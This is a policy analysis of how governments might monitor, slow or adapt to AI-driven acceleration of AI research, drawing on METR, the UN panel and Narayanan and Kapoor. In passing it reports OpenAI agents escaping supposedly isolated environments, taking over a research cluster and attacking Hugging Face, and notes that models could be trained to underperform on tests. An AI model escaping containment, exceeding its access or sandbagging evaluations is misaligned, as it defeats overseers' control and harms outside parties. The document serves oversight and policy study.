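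California comes closest to requiring companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. Developers there must submit quarterly summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but a company could submit one without giving the share of its research that AI does or how fast its unreleased models are improving. If progress became ten times faster, the three months between summaries would also bring as much progress as two and a half years do today.

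The table compares what Chan and colleagues think governments should know with what was public in November 2026.

| Information | Why a government needs it | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI does | To notice the start of an explosion | Different measures from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Pace of progress, including unreleased models | To see whether it is accelerating | METR's estimate for Anthropic, with most key evidence redacted |
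| Limits from computing power, data and training time | To judge whether the acceleration can continue | METR's conclusion for Anthropic, without the full analysis |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | To estimate r | No standard reports |
| Decisions to expand internal use | To check that people still oversee the research | Partial accounts from the companies |

METR found no limit likely to stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it received more detailed information. This shows why a single inspection isn't enough. Embedded evaluators could track these limits continuously, though at present they need a company's invitation.

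ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defending the redactions on the grounds that the details could be "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a company can give the numbers to a regulator in confidence. OpenAI has already called for a legal duty to track and publicly report such indicators, so it would find it awkward to oppose one.

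### Ways to slow research down

Knowing that progress is accelerating helps only if someone can respond. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, or require developers to have adequate safeguards before they expand automated research. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down everything else.

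None of the authorities described so far has a ready-made power to do this. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market, but its authority over a model that a company uses only internally is open to challenge. California can demand information and impose fines. US export controls can keep a model away from foreigners, but Anthropic could still use it for research in the United States. A president might find an emergency power to use, but lawyers would have to work out its limits during the emergency.

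Limiting AI-driven self-improvement also requires defining it. Lorica asks what would count, and the answer isn't obvious when a researcher uses Claude to write code, choose experiments and interpret the results. A limit based on test scores would be easier to write, but developers could train their models to do badly on the tests. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except one it favours.

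Some precautions don't require anyone to agree on how fast AI should advance. Developers could run automated research on networks with no physical connection to the outside world, so that a model couldn't copy itself elsewhere. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from environments that were supposed to be isolated, and they did so again when the company tested its defences in the autumn. A physical gap would inconvenience researchers, but it would be much harder for software to cross.

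### The calls to slow down

On September 12, while METR was examining his company's data, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate internationally.

Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Google DeepMind among the supporters of a slowdown, and Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among its opponents. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is much easier to keep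 than a promise to slow down, because a company loses little of its lead by embedding evaluators.

In a second essay on the subject, Amodei argued that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small, and listed five elements that he thinks any effective AI law should contain. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of racing towards superintelligence while setting an example of responsible practice encourages other companies to race too. Amodei replies in his essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

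Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, and said that the whole industry would probably have to change course. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down or said that governments should make it do so.

By early December, no published measurement appeared to show that the frontier had slowed. METR's figures for Anthropic can't show whether it had. METR's investigation ended on October 29, and the newest model it covered finished training in September or October, so most of the relevant decisions came before Amodei's essay. Later evidence points towards faster progress. On November 10, Anthropic based its decision about the threshold partly on the models it still expected to build. Ten days later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that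 abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

OpenAI paused some training after its agents' break-ins, but its use of AI in research kept growing. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. The company also moved people into safety work, and the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. This may help safety work catch up, but it doesn't by itself slow AI development.

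A voluntary slowdown faces the same collective action problem as a voluntary pause, and some politicians want a law instead. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Wiblin favours slowing down while models are near human level, so that developers have time to check the models' behaviour and work. He cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, though Trump could veto a law requiring a slowdown.

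### Adapting at the same speed

If nobody slows an intelligence explosion, governments will have to adapt to it. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for extreme AI progress, including a plan for losing control of AI, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. They also want officials to use AI safely in their own work to make decisions faster.

Faster decisions would help less where the response depends on physical work. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about hacking, where AI can help both attackers and defenders. The backlog of unpatched software in 2026 is still a reason for caution. Stockpiles, vaccine factories and replacements for old computer systems take years to build, so governments would need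 to start on them before anyone could be sure that an intelligence explosion was coming.

Wiblin wants specialists to draft good AI legislation now, while they have time to think it through. He expects that another shocking incident could make politicians far more willing to act, and that many of those who then write the rules will know little about AI.

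## The argument that preparation lags, and the objections to it

Wiblin's advice to draft AI laws before the next shock depends on a general argument about timing, which many researchers and officials take for granted. It has three premises:

1. AI capabilities change faster than institutions respond.
2. AI can do serious harm before anyone has conclusive evidence of the danger.
3. The necessary safeguards take longer to build than the warning allows.

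If all three are true, preparation has to begin before the evidence is conclusive.

The argument depends on whether building a safeguard takes longer than the time between clear evidence of a danger and serious harm. If it does, a government that waits for the evidence will finish too late. Suppose a network of laboratories for detecting new diseases takes 36 months to build, and the evidence comes 10 months before the harm. Work then has to start at least 26 months before the evidence. Fast progress in AI matters mainly because it can shorten the time between evidence and harm, and it is much less of a problem where the safeguard is quick to build.

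People usually leave out a fourth premise, that the preparation is worth its cost even though the danger may never come. No government can start early on everything, and much of the disagreement is about this premise.

### From the pacing problem to the evidence dilemma

The worry that preparation lags behind technology is older than modern AI. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology: people can easily change a technology at first, when they can't foresee its effects, but by the time they know the effects, changing it is slow and expensive. Legal scholars later called the law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem", a name that Gary Marchant of Arizona State University and his colleagues used in the title of a 2011 book.

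Besides the pacing problem of laws falling behind, policymakers face an evidence dilemma when they don't yet know whether a danger is real. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), those who act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Bengio and his co-authors don't say which mistake is worse, and they make no policy recommendations. They describe the evidence as solid for harm from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity, but they say the evidence for dangers that future systems might bring consists largely of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. They consider it plausible that progress will slow or stop by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

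The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities for a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI regained control, so the judgement arguably still holds, but anyone relying on the report would have had little reason to expect the incident so soon.

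The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in 2025, and the panel's 40 members published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on July 1. They write that policymakers need evidence for important decisions, but that by the time it exists "it might be too late". The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this dilemma, and Bengio, who chairs that report, also co-chairs the panel, so its statement is not independent confirmation.

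The panel goes further than the earlier report on pace. It states that AI development already exceeds the world's capacity to reduce and govern the risks, and that traditional policymaking has not kept up. It cites one source for the claim about policymaking, a research project on what AI technologies will look like in ten years. Its detailed evidence is mostly about measurement problems, such as tests that have become too easy and models that recognise when they are being tested.

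The panel also lists ways to measure AI better, including harder and more realistic tests, research on models' internal workings, and tracking incidents after release. It concludes that the evidence dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". Governments can therefore get evidence sooner, as well as act without it, although the panel notes that few organisations have invested enough in the necessary tests.

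Some accounts of the panel's work went beyond its findings. The news agency IPS (2026) reported that AI was "far outpacing" governments' capacity to regulate it, although the panel didn't use the word "far" in its statements about pace. A United Nations press release (2026) stated that current safeguards "cannot keep pace", which makes a current problem sound permanent. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), relays a warning that the window for effective global governance may not stay open for long. The panel wrote that this window "remains open".

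The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This is his political conclusion, and it may be good advice, but the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Mila reports that the co-chairs presented the document as a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere.

### Why faster AI may not mean faster change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that better AI doesn't change society until people put it to use, which takes a long time. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

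They divide the process into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and use spreads through society. Each step has its own speed limit. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

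The UN panel describes a similar sequence, and its evidence on jobs suggests that institutions make a large difference. In the United States, a Stanford study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen roughly 15% relative to others. The same researchers put the gap at 19% in August 2026. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

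This objection is strong against predictions of sudden, economy-wide change, but weaker when applied to safety. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when developers build it. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with a route to the internet already counts as deployment. But in that case, deployment can begin inside a developer long before any customer adopts the model, so slow adoption would not protect people from attacks like this one.

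Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge another exception in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Private individuals don't either. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and the UN panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, well ahead of the evidence on safety.

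*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the thesis more broadly. It rejects six of the thesis's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that society shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. One important disagreement is about AI that improves itself. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to this. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes that view harder to defend. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on it, because they think the limits on AI's power lie mostly in the outside world, where better AI design can't remove them.

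### What the slower forecasts imply

Other people doubt that capabilities will keep improving so quickly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. If these forecasts are right, governments have over 20 years to prepare for AGI.

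These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree it had arrived by then. The definition is also demanding, since AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system can be dangerous while falling far short of that standard. For example, a model that hacks well but is a mediocre lawyer would not count as AGI, but defenders would still have to deal with it. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

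A late date for AGI is therefore a reasonable argument against rushing to redesign the tax system for a world without jobs, but hospitals can infer very little from it about when to expect more capable cyberattacks.

Even if forecasters agreed on how fast AI will advance, they would still disagree about its effects, leaving much of the argument about how fast society must adapt unresolved. The UN panel cites a large survey in which the median economist expected US productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030, and by up to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement among the experts remained when they considered the same scenario for AI, and they differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb it.

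### The cost of acting too early

Few people deny that AI can cause harm before there is conclusive evidence of it. This may already have happened with chatbots that people use for emotional support. The UN panel mentions studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and court cases alleging that people died because chatbots failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. But that doesn't mean governments should act on every early warning, because a hasty remedy can also do harm.

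Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of encryption. The US government feared that encryption software would help criminals hide from the police. It restricted exports, proposed that the software include a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under an arms export law. Court rulings and later government decisions undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but they underestimated how much everyone else would need it.

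Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity because of harm nobody has demonstrated yet, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

They also fear that one restriction will lead to another. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability from spreading could begin by restricting the leading companies' models. If open-weight models reached the same level a few months later, it would have to restrict those too, and perhaps eventually require a licence for every release. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

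Early action is riskier still when nobody knows which measures work. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Lawmakers can also easily prepare for the wrong technology. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, had no provisions for general-purpose models.

These are good arguments against early bans, but they are much less persuasive against preparation that a government can reverse. If a government hires model evaluators, rehearses an emergency or requires companies to report break-ins, and the danger doesn't appear, it has wasted some money but hasn't stopped anyone from building a useful product. A law with an expiry date would also be less likely to entrench a mistake, because it would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

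Governments and developers can also decide early and act later, as with an if-then commitment. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could relax these safeguards if later evidence was reassuring.

### Whether governments could catch up in a crisis

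Governments can act quickly when a new danger alarms them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the response to the Flash Crash a good example of how society can regulate such a danger once it appears. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. High-speed automated trading probably played a part. Regulators approved circuit breakers for individual shares five weeks later.

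The regulators could act so fast because they had already introduced circuit breakers for the whole market after the crash of 1987, so they had a design to adapt, the legal authority to approve it, and stock exchanges that could put it into practice. The losses were also mostly reversible, and exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades. A government facing an escaped AI model would have none of these advantages unless it had arranged them beforehand. Legislators can approve money in days, as the US Congress has shown, but they can't produce experienced staff or working computers as quickly.

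AI itself could speed up the response, as it did when Mozilla repaired Firefox. It can also speed up the collection of evidence. According to the UN panel, AI may have cut the work of sifting through scientific papers by about 60% in some research settings.

The panel's most encouraging example of faster administration is food aid. Aid programmes combine weather data, satellite images and crop conditions to predict shortages, and a bad enough forecast triggers payments to households before the crisis fully develops. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that this early help lets people eat more regularly and sell fewer of their possessions. Automated monitoring can also cut reporting time from weeks or months to hours.

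The programmes save time partly because they set in advance which forecast will trigger a payment. The panel adds that lasting results depend on making these systems part of national institutions. This suggests that AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but helps less when a government has not decided how to respond.

### Building resilience instead

Much of AI policy aims to limit what models can do or who can use them. In 2024 AI governance researchers argued that controls on capabilities would probably become less practical and less effective over time, so society should also reduce the harm that a given level of AI capability can do. They called this societal adaptation. Britain did something similar with cars, using speed limits and road safety campaigns to protect pedestrians.

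In this approach, harm develops in three stages. Someone uses AI in a dangerous way, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the consequences. The table applies the approach to two kinds of attack.

| Aim | Ransomware attack on a hospital | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the dangerous use | Prosecute criminal gangs and close their AI accounts | Screen orders for synthetic DNA and control dangerous materials |
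| Defend against the initial harm | Keep medical equipment on a separate network | Detect outbreaks early and provide protective equipment |
| Remedy the consequences | Restore records from backups and send patients elsewhere | Treat the sick and distribute vaccines |

Most of these measures work no matter which AI model an attacker uses, or whether the attacker uses AI at all, so governments can start on them without a precise forecast of AI progress.

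Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred answer to AI risk is resilience. They point out that society dealt with early computer worms mainly by improving software, installing updates faster and paying people to report flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. They admit the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down some of the largest shopping sites on the internet. Bengio and colleagues also consider resilience important, because they expect other safeguards to fail sometimes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, presents resilience as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy, which might appeal to governments that think safety measures slow progress.

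Without public funding, schools, hospitals and water companies would have to pay for resilience although they had no say in building the models, while AI companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor write, would bear none of the costs that restrictions on releases impose on them. Resilience also requires many organisations to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US federal government is bad at this, and they blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have accumulated over decades.

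It also isn't an alternative to preparing early, because protecting a country's hospitals takes years and has to begin before anyone can prove that an attack is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and want governments to invest heavily now. They reject the claim that AI will transform society quickly, but they largely agree with its proponents that governments should prepare early, at least for deliberate misuse.

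They disagree more deeply with the AI Futures Project about loss of control. A society can recover from a ransomware attack because the attackers can't stop it from rebuilding, but it might not recover from an AI system that outwitted every attempt to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that kind of superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and think people can keep AI under control without major scientific breakthroughs. Someone who thinks they may be wrong has a reason to want limits on AI development as well as resilience.

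### A danger that leaves time, and one that doesn't

Hospital software is a case where society can often wait for evidence before acting. Epic, an American medical records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

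Suppose that a far more capable AI system has a similar hidden fault. In this example, with invented numbers, 5% of hospitals use the system when the first failures come to light, and another 6% adopt it each year. Regulators take 18 months to require independent testing, by which time 14% of hospitals use it. Some patients will have suffered, which is a good reason to test such tools earlier. But the new rule will benefit the 86% of hospitals that have yet to adopt the system, and the rest can switch it off.

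The calculation depends on hospitals being slow to adopt AI. Patients can describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home without a hospital's approval, so the calculation doesn't apply to them. According to the UN panel, about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness.

A biological attack leaves much less time. The United Nations panel writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The first conclusive evidence might be an outbreak, in which case W would be close to zero.

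COVID-19 gives some idea of B. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020. On December 2, less than 11 months later, Britain approved the first vaccine backed by results from large trials. By then, about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts. The vaccine's development was unusually fast, and possible only because researchers had worked on the underlying technology for decades. If AI had halved the time, people would still have waited more than five months for the first doses, and longer for enough of them.

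The useful measures against this danger are those in place before an attack, such as DNA screening, early detection of outbreaks, and stocks of protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act now to make these harder to get. These obstacles make an attack less likely, but they don't give anyone more warning if one succeeds.

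### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Many of these disputes are over factual questions that evidence could help answer, such as how fast capabilities improve, how long a new ability takes to reach criminals, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether a particular safeguard works. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people disagree even about things they could observe today, such as how fast AI is spreading. They are planning an early warning system to identify when AI agents become capable enough to have transformative effects in the real world.

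Other disputes would continue even if everyone had the same information. Imagine two ministers who agree that a safeguard costs $1 billion, that the disaster it guards against would cost $80 billion, that it would prevent half the damage, and that the chance of the disaster is 1%. The expected saving is:

0.01 × 0.5 × $80 billion = $400 million

A minister who compares only the averages would refuse the safeguard, since it costs more than it would save on average. A second minister who agrees with the first on the facts might still accept it, for the same reason that people insure their houses even though premiums usually exceed the expected payout. A third who put the chance above 2.5% would expect the safeguard to pay for itself on average, so her disagreement with the first would be factual.

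Who should bear the burden is also a question of values. A ban on open-weight models might prevent some attacks, but it would take a useful tool from many people who have done nothing wrong. Even with better forecasts of how many attacks the ban would prevent, governments would still have to decide whether preventing them justified it.

At present, developers often make these choices themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a model's risk is acceptable before the model is released. Even if a government could measure the risk perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to adopt a limit as strict as Stuart Russell's.

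The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. An official who says that "the evidence isn't there yet" may think the danger is unlikely, or that the proposed rule would be too burdensome no matter how likely the danger is. A simple way to tell is to ask what evidence would change the official's mind. If none would, more research won't resolve the dispute.

People on both sides support some of the same measures, including transparency requirements, audits, and legal protection for independent safety researchers. These would produce evidence about the disputed facts without committing anyone to a ban. As of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on any of them. Companies have since promised outside audits under the White House Accord, but the promise is not binding.
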